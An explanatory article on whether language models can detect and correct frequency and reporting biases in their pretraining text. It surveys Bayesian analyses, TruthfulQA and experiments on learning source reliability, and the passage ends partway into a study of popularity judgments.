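# Can language models recognize that their pretraining distribution is a biased prior?

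## What it would mean for a model to doubt its training data

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. Researchers call this first and longest stage of training pretraining. A later stage, post-training, turns the result into an assistant that answers questions or a system that works through problems at length.

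Most of what a language model can state about the world comes from its pretraining text, which is a poor sample of the world. Some claims, names and numbers appear in it far more often than their truth or importance justifies. A person who learns that everything she has read on a subject came from one newspaper may trust her own opinions less, even before she sees a contrary fact. Researchers have begun to ask whether a language model can doubt what it learned from its pretraining text in a similar way. A model's "belief" here means only what the model asserts and acts on consistently across questions, whether or not it has inner experience.

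### Prediction, priors and Bayes' rule

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues give the example of "I wrote a", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle". To write an answer, the program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Training compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in the training text, then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make that token more probable. It does this for false sentences in the same way as for true ones.

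A model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers before it weighs the evidence in the prompt. Bayes' rule is the theorem that fixes how evidence should change such probabilities. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times as probable the evidence would be if one answer were correct as it would be if the other were. The odds on the left are the posterior odds.

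McCoy and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to language models. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor measures how well an answer fits the prompt, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. When a task has exactly one right answer, the first factor alone should determine the output, because it is zero for every wrong answer. But a trained network's estimate of this factor is rarely perfect, so several wrong answers keep some probability, and P(output) then affects which answer is most probable.

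Any set of conditional probabilities factors in this way, so the equation does not show that a network stores a prior and multiplies by it. The analysis does predict that errors will favor common text, most strongly where the model's interpretation of the prompt is least certain.

### Counting twenty-nine letters

Suppose a prompt contains the letter m 29 times and asks how many there are. Suppose also (the figures are invented) that the training text mentions "30" twenty times as often as "29", and that the model's reading of the letters favors 29 by 5 to 1. Leaving all other numbers aside, the odds for 30 over 29 are

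20/1 × 1/5 = 4/1

So the model gives 30 a probability of 80% and answers wrongly. With a uniform prior, which treats the two numbers as equally likely beforehand, the answer would depend only on the reading of the letters, and 29 would be five times as likely as 30.

The updating here is sound, since prior odds of 20 to 1 and contrary evidence of 5 to 1 should give 4 to 1. The problem is the prior odds. "30" is common in text because people round and because many months have thirty days, and neither fact bears on how many letters somebody typed into a prompt. The same odds would work well for guessing the next number on a random web page, so whether a prior is biased depends on the task.

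A right answer, however, does not prove that the prior has changed. If the model came to read the letters ten times as reliably, so that the evidence favored 29 by 50 to 1, then 29 would win by 2.5 to 1 with the prior unchanged. Real models do make the error of giving a more common answer instead of the right one. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) argue that Llama 3 8B had the information for the right answer when it made this error.

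### How text departs from the world

Researchers use "exposure" to mean the number of times a claim or entity occurs in a model's training text. Frequency bias is the error of favoring what had high exposure over what is correct. High exposure can mislead for at least three reasons.

One bias in training text is that people do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme described this mismatch in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They ran Knext, a program that extracts general claims from sentences, on a large collection of books, news and blogs. Almost a million of the extracted claims were that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 were that a person may have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed". The United States had 83 airplane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle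 crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the mismatch to speakers leaving out what their listeners already know and dwelling on what will interest them. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes that text over-represents unlikely events and under-represents likely ones, while impossible events hardly appear, so a model learns to rule out the impossible more easily than to tell the likely from the unlikely.

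Text also repeats falsehoods. Knext extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the reverse claim. A majority vote gives the right answer here, but Gordon and Van Durme point out that repeatedly reading that Barack Obama was born in Kenya would not make the claim reliable.

Text also goes out of date, as with the many sentences that call George Bush the president. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, give the example of pandemic safety advice. The early recommendations fill the web, and by the time they change, fewer people are writing about them. Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, after which its training text contains little or nothing, so the newest corrections may be missing altogether.

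These skews need different corrections. For under-reported facts, it helps to consider how often people would mention them if they were true. For repeated falsehoods, it matters who copied whom, and for stale text, it matters when it was written. A blanket rule of distrusting common claims would reject the true claim that the Earth orbits the Sun along with the false claim that Obama was born in Kenya.

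Skewed text can carry information about its own skew, which matters because a language model that has only text can check it only against other text. Gordon and Van Durme point out that writers reveal facts they don't state. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, give some reason to think that models pick up such information. They asked large models, including PaLM and GPT-3, for the typical colors of objects, which writers seldom state. Earlier work had found that small models exaggerate the skew in the text, and Liu and colleagues concluded that very large ones overcome some forms of it. These results suggest that a model can answer correctly despite some skew in its training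 text, but they don't show that it discounted any of that text. A model that has learned from presuppositions may simply have better evidence.

### Four abilities

Scholten and colleagues, psychologists at Tübingen, take the term "metacognitive myopia" from research on people, where it describes using the information in a sample accurately while being almost unaware of where the sample came from. They illustrate it with Wittgenstein's image of a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to assure himself that its report is true. They argue that language models lack both monitoring, which means tracking features that bear on the reliability of one's own output, and control, which means using those features to change the output. Their argument is theoretical and rests mostly on classifying known biases. It is more useful for identifying what to look for than as evidence that models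 lack these abilities.

What to look for is meta-level doubt: lower confidence in a belief because of how the model came by it, for instance from a skewed sample. Going over the letters a second time is ordinary doubt. Meta-level doubt would involve registering that 30 had a head start before the count began. It breaks down into four abilities that a test can examine separately:

1. describing the skew in general terms, for instance by stating that web text over-reports dramatic events;
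2. detecting which of the model's own beliefs the skew affects;
3. correcting those beliefs by the right amount;
4. doing so for a bias that nobody has named, in the prompt or in the training text.

Description is the easiest to elicit but is very weak evidence of doubt. The training text includes papers, news stories and forum threads about bias in language models. A model that completes "language models trained on web text tend to" with "reproduce its biases" has therefore produced a common continuation, as a model guided only by frequency would, and it might still answer 30.

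To detect a skew in its training data, a model has to distinguish the answers that the skew has distorted from those it has not. A model that attaches a warning about biased data to every answer does not do this. To score detection, a researcher needs an independent measure of the skew, such as counts from the training corpus, which are available only for models whose training text is open.

A model can correct too little or too much, as the counting example shows. Suppose the evidence from reading the letters always favors the true length by 5 to 1, whether the list has 29 letters or 30.

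| Prior odds | Result on a list of 29 | Result on a list of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 to 1 for 30 (from text) | 4 to 1 for 30, wrong | 100 to 1 for 30, right |
| Even (uniform) | 5 to 1 for 29, right | 5 to 1 for 30, right |
| 10 to 1 for 29 (overcorrected) | 50 to 1 for 29, right | 2 to 1 for 29, wrong |

An experimenter who tested only lists of 29 would rate the overcorrected model highest, because it gives the right answer with the most confidence. A test of correction also has to include cases where the common answer is correct.

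The last ability is the hardest to test because a prompt that names the bias reveals part of the answer. If the prompt tells the model to ignore how common a number is, the person who wrote it has already detected the bias. Publication causes the same problem more slowly, because researchers' descriptions of a bias enter the text on which developers train later models. Tests are therefore limited to biases that experimenters plant themselves or that nobody had described before the model's knowledge cutoff.

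### Where the question came from

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the standard test of whether models repeat falsehoods from their training data. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The paper distinguishes two sources of error. GPT-3 got 1241 × 123 wrong because it hadn't learned the patterns in its training text well enough, but its answer that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck came from learning those patterns well. The paper calls the second kind of error an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement with high likelihood on the training distribution. A better learner should make fewer arithmetic errors and produce more imitative falsehoods.

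The best model answered 58% of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully, against 94% for a human participant. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as would be expected if models learn misconceptions from their training data. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, and only the largest of the four sizes shown gave the superstition about bad luck. Larger models did better on questions with the same syntax but no misconception behind them, which counts against the idea that the phrasing alone confused them. However, the 58% does not measure accuracy on ordinary questions, since Lin and colleagues kept 437 of the 817 questions because GPT-3 did not consistently answer them correctly.

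The trend with size has since reversed, and the most capable models now often score highest, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. These scores don't establish that capable models have learned to discount popular myths, because a model could also score well by using cues in the answer choices or by having seen the correct answers in training. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as word count and the number of negations. According to the paper's project page, the classifier was right 68.9% of the time on the two-choice version without seeing the question, where guessing would give 50%. These results show that language models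 could have used such cues, not that they did. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also notes evidence that the benchmark has leaked into training data. A model that has read in a list of well-known myths that mirrors do not bring bad luck can answer that question correctly without doubting any of its training data.

McCoy and colleagues instead used tasks that involve no false beliefs and in which popularity should not matter. They argued that one should predict a system's failures from the problem it was trained to solve, which for a language model is predicting internet text. They tested five models on eleven tasks, including decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was an improbable string of words, although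 the steps are the same for both. Its errors tended toward more common text. Where the message read that names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities in a rarer cipher, it returned the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Under the Bayesian analysis, this is the expected result when the letters supply almost no evidence and the prior determines the output.

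The effect was weaker but still present in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of a list of words, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version, which is rare in text. This looks more like a more accurate reading of the input than a changed prior, though o1's reasoning was hidden and the experiments could not separate the two.

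Current models can count past 29 letters. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) had 205 models count identical items. In the median measurement, counting was reliable up to 50 items, while Claude Fable 5 counted reliably to 317. Past its limit, a model fails abruptly, and many of its wrong answers are round numbers regardless of the true count. The prior should show in these answers, because the model no longer has evidence of the count. But people also give round numbers when they estimate, so a model that has lost count may be rounding sensibly.

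## When learning from conflicting text favours truth over frequency

### Why prediction reproduces frequencies

Suppose a training corpus answers the same question in 1,000 documents, with A in 900 of them and B in the other 100. For each document, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that appeared. Researchers call this measure cross-entropy. If the model gives A the probability q, its average loss is

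−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.9, where it comes to about 0.33. Now suppose B is true and a model gives it a probability of 99%. That model's loss is about 4.15, almost thirteen times as high, so further training would push it back toward A.

The calculation assumes that the documents look alike until the answer appears. If A occurs on gossip sites and B in encyclopedias, a model minimizes its loss by predicting A in gossip-site text and B in encyclopedia text. It can therefore learn which answer each kind of text contains, but the loss does not depend on which answer is true.

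Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalise the argument. They consider all the answers to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the total probability of these answers differs from their share of the training distribution, scaling those probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss. Training should therefore shrink this gap, which the paper writes as δ. A model with a small gap is calibrated, in roughly the sense that a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. But the model is calibrated to its training text, so its probabilities match the world only as well as the text does.

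Kalai and colleagues then prove that a calibrated model must make errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their bound covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. The bound holds with at least 99% probability for any learning algorithm. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms together subtract about 2 percentage points, so if 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once, a calibrated model will get at least about 18% wrong.

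Facts seen once matter because of an estimator that Alan Turing devised, which uses the share of observations that have occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. A corpus that mentions many birthdays only once probably omits many others, and a calibrated model has to guess at those. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid wrong guesses by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list, but it would no longer be calibrated.

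The bound explains why models make more errors about rarely mentioned facts. Reweighting the text could not correct these errors, because the text lacks the information. A popular falsehood is different, because the text may contain good evidence against it. Kalai and colleagues mention this case only under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", without a formal analysis.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal analysis of how frequent associations can override the evidence in a prompt. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Text usually pairs short distances with walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. In its analysis, the odds of the tempting answer over the correct one are at least roughly the ratio of the two associations' training frequencies, multiplied by the ratio of how strongly each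 association predicts its answer. However, the theorem assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two associations, so the prior determines the answer. It describes what happens when a model ignores the decisive detail, but doesn't show that models must ignore it. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the models usually answered correctly, with error rates ranging from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model.

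Always taking a model's most probable answer can be more accurate than matching the frequencies in its training text, and it requires no knowledge of the sources. Suppose a source gives the right answer 70% of the time and a random one otherwise. A model that copies this distribution will be wrong about as often as the source, but its most probable answer will always be right. *Transcendence* (2024) proves this for a single noisy expert, using a low temperature, a setting that favors more probable outputs when sampling. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that with many experts, the method requires uncorrelated errors. If 900 of 1,000 documents share the same error, taking the most probable answer raises the chance of repeating it from 90% to 100%.

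### Nine hundred documents against a hundred

A learner that tracked sources could reach the opposite conclusion from the same 1,000 documents. Suppose all 900 documents supporting A copy one source that is right 60% of the time on questions like this one. The 100 documents supporting B come from three independent sources, each right 80% of the time. Exactly one of the two answers is correct, and the prior odds are even.

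If A is correct, then its one source was right and B's three sources were all wrong. If B is correct, A's source was wrong and the other three were right. The odds of A over B are therefore

(0.6 × 0.2³) / (0.4 × 0.8³) = 0.0048 / 0.2048 ≈ 0.023

which gives A a probability of about 2%. The 900 documents count as one piece of testimony because the copies would have appeared whether or not the original was right.

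| What the learner takes into account | Probability of A |
| --- | --- |
| Document counts only | 90% |
| Reliability, with every document as independent testimony | almost 100% |
| Reliability and copying | 2% |
| Reliability and copying, if B's three sources also copied one original | 27% |

Knowing the sources' reliability misleads the learner here unless it also knows who copied whom. Without knowing about the copying, it would weigh 900 factors of 1.5 in favor of A against 100 factors of 4 in favor of B, and arrive at odds of about 10⁹⁸ to 1 for A, the wrong answer.

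The corpus does not include these reliabilities, so the learner has to estimate them from other questions. It can score a source on claims it can verify by arithmetic or from many unrelated sources. It can also use shared mistakes to detect copying, because independent writers seldom make the same unusual error. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) studies this problem for databases that merge contradictory values from sources that may depend on one another.

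Pretraining rewards such estimates only where they improve prediction. Knowing that B is true helps a model predict text by people who dealt with the facts directly, but not the next copy of A. If documents disagreed about whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Rome, for example, knowing the right answer would help a model predict train timetables, hotel reviews and directions. Pretraining offers little reward for correcting a falsehood that affects little other text, such as a wrong date of birth for a minor figure.

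### When the text cannot reveal its own bias

Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem states that if jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this independence rarely holds. Independence requires that the votes have no common cause later than the defendant's guilt or innocence, but jurors in one courtroom also see the same evidence. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right therefore approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, the majority will be wrong in that case even with a million jurors.

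The same limit applies to text. Let p be the true share of accidents that are dramatic, and suppose writers are k times as likely to report a dramatic accident as an ordinary one. The share of dramatic accidents in the text is then

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

A corpus in which half the reported accidents are dramatic fits a world where half of all accidents are dramatic and writers are equally likely to report either kind (p = 0.5, k = 1). It fits equally well a world where a tenth are dramatic and writers are nine times as likely to report those (p = 0.1, k = 9). Both worlds produce the same text with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however much more text from the same writers is added.

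Estimating sources' reliability from how often they agree runs into a related problem. If every source is right 80% of the time on a set of yes-or-no questions, the resulting documents are identical to those from a world where all the true answers are reversed and every source is wrong 80% of the time. A learner can choose between the two worlds only if it starts by assuming that sources are usually right, or if it can check some of the answers by other means.

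To correct a bias from its training data alone, a model needs some text that the bias did not shape in the same way. The web often contains such text, including official accident figures and essays about why newspapers prefer to cover plane crashes. But some omissions are nearly universal, such as people's habit of not mentioning what everyone knows. To correct for these, a model must rely on indirect clues or on its prior assumptions about how people write.

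### Learning which sources to believe

The calculation shows what an ideal learner could do. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests experimentally whether ordinary training produces anything like it.

Researchers took Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and trained it further on questions and answers about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. The training text also contained definitions linking aliases to people, such as "xyz Cleopatra", each preceded by one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers about the alias, while definitions with the other always disagreed. For example, a definition with the second tag might link abc to Socrates when the answers about abc fitted somebody else. Since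 both tags were random strings, the model could learn which tag was reliable only from how well its definitions predicted the answers.

In the next stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases. Every definition was correct, and the tag was the only clue to its reliability. Afterward, the model answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. Earlier training had made the model learn more from new statements that seemed to come from a reliable source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how to learn although nobody designed the training for that purpose.

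The effect varied as one would expect if the model was tracking reliability. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, a wrong definition with the reliable tag influenced the model more than a correct one with the unreliable tag. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. A weak version also appeared in a much smaller model trained from scratch on a toy number task, so the effect does not depend on pretraining on web text.

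Some results fit less well with the idea that the model had learned to rely on a source. On a direct test of which person an alias referred to, definitions with a tag the model had never seen worked better than definitions with the reliable tag, a result that Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. The effect also depended on word order, and disappeared on the direct test when the person's name came before the alias.

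They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell which tag had accompanied an alias. In the standard setup the probe did no better than chance. The tag therefore probably affected what the model stored, and the model is unlikely to recall the tag when it answers and discount the definition then. Such a model would discount by source without remembering the source. If it later learned that a trusted source was a fraud, it might have no way to find the beliefs that came from it.

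Other researchers had reported a similar result in 2023 with the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included demonstrations that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model to describe the remaining 20. It gave the TechNews description 98% of the time when all the demonstrations agreed with TechNews, 92% when three quarters did, and 60% when they were evenly split. Both outlets described every chatbot, so the model could not have picked the better source by counting descriptions. But the test only required the model to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable one were inconclusive.

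*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both sets of results as inference to a hypothesis that explains the data, namely that one source is reliable. An experiment with simulated speakers suggests that such hypotheses can extend to sources with a limited record. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes a small transformer trained from scratch on arithmetic equations written by "agents", some more truthful than others. When several agents had similar rates of truthfulness, the model applied what it had learned about an agent to operations on which it had never seen that agent. The more truthful the agent, the more probability the model gave to the correct answer. Without a cluster of similar agents, the results varied widely. A model may therefore need truthful sources that resemble one another before it can treat truthfulness as a shared trait.

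A web page's address is a natural tag, and several groups have tested whether including addresses helps pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven eighths of the training text was junk, which sharply reduced how much useful knowledge the model stored. Adding a special token to the useful documents recovered some of that loss, even without any explanation of what the token meant. But as Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, "useful" here referred to how often documents about a subject appeared, not whether they agreed with other text. The model had therefore learned to favor a source whose facts recur, which is quite different from learning to doubt repetition.

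On real web text, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with each document's URL performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) offers two explanations for this kind of faster learning: models may learn to prioritize useful sources, or URLs may help them organize a large corpus without learning which groups of documents are good. The quality labels' lack of effect fits the second explanation somewhat better. But faster learning doesn't show which of two contradictory claims a model will favour.

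### Agreement as a stand-in for truth

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two contradictory biographies, which differed in date and place of birth, university, subject and employer. For example, one version was written in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel, with five texts for each. After training Llama 2 7B on both, they measured how often the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability. A model with no preference would score 50%.

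The model preferred newspapers to novels in 63.9% of cases and to social media in 60.7%. It preferred correctly spelled text to misspelled text in 59.5%. It preferred newspapers and scientific reports about equally. The preference for newspapers over novels was much stronger for dates of birth (80.1%) than for employers (55.0%). This preference was just as strong when the test statements read like a novel, so it did not come from a match between training and test style. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies 13 open models for a related preference among sources named in the prompt.

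Both versions were equally common in the added training text, so the preference must have come from something the model had learned earlier. Li and colleagues propose that models learn which features of a text are associated with agreement with the rest of the corpus, and give more weight to new text that has those features. They tested this by inventing two groups of newspapers that gave conflicting accounts of fictional people. For some of these people, extra neutral documents supported one group's version over the other's. For the rest, the only evidence was one document from each group. When the neutral documents supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between the two versions for this second set of people. As the support became more lopsided, the model increasingly favoured the versions from the group that the neutral documents had usually supported. It also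 learned to distinguish the groups when the only cue was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

The same method could undo a preference learned in pretraining. The preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when the documents supported both equally, and it reversed when nine documents supported novels for every one that supported newspapers.

These results are the clearest sign that a model can judge a source on some claims and apply that judgment to others. But the people were fictional, so a source could only count as reliable by agreeing with most of the other documents. In the 900-copies example, sources that repeated A could gain credibility because they agreed with the majority, while the three careful sources behind B would lose some. If many of a source's claims were popular errors, trusting it for agreeing with the majority would increase the frequency bias and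 spread it to claims that had never been popular.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on text that didn't identify its sources. The text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would favour neither solution.

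Researchers usually test whether a model prefers the truth by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. A model that only matches frequencies can pass this test. If half the answers in the corpus are correct and the errors are split evenly among ten forms, the model will give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong form 5%. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that the program generating the corpus could have produced. On this measure, the correct answer's share is exactly 50% for such a model.

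When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability. The usual comparison would have given a figure of 87.4%. Smaller models showed no preference on this corpus, but the measure is biased against them because they lose probability to answers that never occurred.

When the errors came from one false rule applied consistently, the preference vanished. Models at the four main sizes preferred the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, and the share moved closer to 50% once Krestnikov adjusted for the false solutions being slightly shorter. The models also preferred the true version in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs when a fixed mapping replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". A consistent false rule is as easy to learn as the true one, whereas a model has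 to memorize each random error separately or predict it badly.

In a further test, the wrong answers were as varied as before, but the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of them appeared. Krestnikov ran this test on larger models:

| Errors in the training text | Correct share, 418 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 56.8% | 56.6% |
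| One consistent false rule | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Varied, but predictable from one digit | 44.7% | 43.7% |

Predictable errors thus lowered the correct share below the level expected from a model with no preference. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved toward the false system or had only become less sure of the true one. A 474-million-parameter model still favoured the correct answer over the specific wrong answer that the digit selected, giving the correct answer 65.1% of their combined probability.

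Frequency mattered a great deal when the errors were consistent. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models preferred it in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. When the errors were instead random, with four for every correct solution, the correct answer made up a fifth of the text but received 36.1% of the probability. The errors split the rest, so the correct answer could easily be the most probable single answer.

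A popular myth is more like the consistent false rule than the random errors, because people who repeat a myth all say the same thing. These experiments therefore suggest that training filters out typing mistakes and muddled memories much better than it filters out shared misconceptions. The finding has at least one exception, which Krestnikov can't explain: models favored the correct answer (55.6%) when the false rule affected only the first multiplication in a problem. An earlier version of the paper also argued that models favor whichever system of answers is shortest to describe, but Krestnikov withdrew that claim after the better measure removed the evidence for it.

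### What artificial corpora leave out

None of these experiments tested the case of the 900 copies, in which a false claim is far more common than the true one but comes from a visibly worse source. Krestnikov varied frequency but supplied no sources, and the experiments with tags and outlets either gave rival claims equal space or had no rival claims. Together they show that source and frequency can each influence a model, but not which prevails when they conflict.

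The sources were also simpler than real ones. Each had a fixed reliability and a clear label, and the reliable ones were reliable about everything. A real website may be reliable about train times but not about medicine, and a copied claim may appear on thousands of sites with no visible connection. When researchers have implanted false beliefs using realistic generated documents, how credible the documents seemed has had only a weak effect on the models' beliefs.

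Invented facts also can't be checked against other facts. If a corpus gives a fictional woman two birthdays, nothing else the model has learned can show which is correct. Real falsehoods usually conflict with other evidence. The claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, for example, is inconsistent with the paths of spacecraft. A model that has learned enough physics might reject such a claim even if the corpus repeated it often and consistently. Experiments on artificial corpora can therefore underestimate what a large model could correct, although the clean labels in these corpora can have the opposite effect.

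Model size adds to the uncertainty. Several of the effects grew with scale or were missing from the smallest models, so their absence in a model of 10 million parameters is weak evidence that a model thousands of times larger would lack them. But the effects may not keep growing, since the preference for correct answers that Krestnikov measured was no stronger at 3.08 billion parameters than at 418 million.

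### Abilities that come and go during pretraining

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models from real pretraining runs instead. They ran the same tests on a long series of released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The checkpoints came from OLMo3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion.

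One test checks whether a model learns to label claims by truth or by plausibility. The prompt first gives the model obvious claims labeled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then presents either a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or a common misconception, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model that has learned from the examples to judge truth should label these correctly, and one that has learned to judge plausibility should get them wrong. The test used 287 surprising truths and 277 misconceptions.

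Performance did not improve steadily during training. The models switched between labeling by truth and labeling by plausibility, sometimes from one checkpoint to the next. The obvious examples fit both rules equally well, so a low score means that the model used plausibility when it could have used truth, not that it lacked the relevant facts. This default matters if a model is supposed to doubt what merely sounds familiar.

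Another test reversed familiar labels. The prompt showed the model dozens of film reviews, with praise labelled "negative" and criticism labelled "positive", and then asked it to label a new review. To answer correctly, the model had to follow the examples despite a very strong association learned in pretraining. On one set of long reviews, the small models consistently kept to the usual meanings, while the large ones often followed the examples. But this ability was also inconsistent, and it is weaker than meta-level doubt because the prompt itself supplied the correction.

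In a simple arithmetic test, the answers to the example problems ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next problem instead of continuing the sequence. OLMo3 32B's score swung from 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training to 0% after 2.19 trillion, then back to 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable over the same period, so the models had not become worse at everything. The swings also appeared in the underlying probabilities, so they did not come from small changes tipping answers over a threshold. A single further training step barely changed the results, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues favor the explanation that shallow and general ways of solving a problem compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent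 training data determine which prevails. In a small experiment on the same arithmetic test, they continued training on data chosen to encourage one or the other, and the model adopted whichever the data encouraged. This suggests that the data play a role, but it does not establish that the two ways of solving a problem compete for capacity.

Individual checkpoints also behaved inconsistently across similar tests. Across checkpoints, the correlation between following reversed labels on one set of film reviews and doing so on another was only 0.43, though correlations were generally higher in the larger models. So a checkpoint that can override one learned association won't necessarily override a similar one.

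Some of these differences survive post-training. Wen and colleagues chose two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model, one that had done well on their tests after 4.5 trillion tokens and one that had done badly after 4.9 trillion. After identical training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. They did not report whether the earlier checkpoint was still better at telling what is true from what is merely plausible.

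## How closely model judgments follow training counts, and whether models can say so

Researchers who build an artificial corpus know exactly what their model was trained on. Outsiders lack this information for most commercial models, so they estimate exposure from other text. McCoy and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4 counted more accurately when the correct answer was a number common in C4, a public collection of web text. Ai2, however, publishes the training text for its OLMo models, so anyone with enough storage can index it and count how often a name occurs.

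These counts are crude. They record that a document mentions France, but not what it says about France. Because "us" is an alias of the United States, a careless search would also count every use of the pronoun. Counts of whole facts predict performance well. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall common facts more reliably than rare ones, and that this pattern appears early in training. Counts of short strings of words do much worse. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), their frequency in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus, was only a weak and noisy predictor of false answers.

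### Asking a model what is popular

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They randomly sampled people, places, organizations, artworks and products from Wikidata, a public database, and counted how often each one appeared in the training data. For each of the five types, they kept the 200 entities with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, 2,000 in total.

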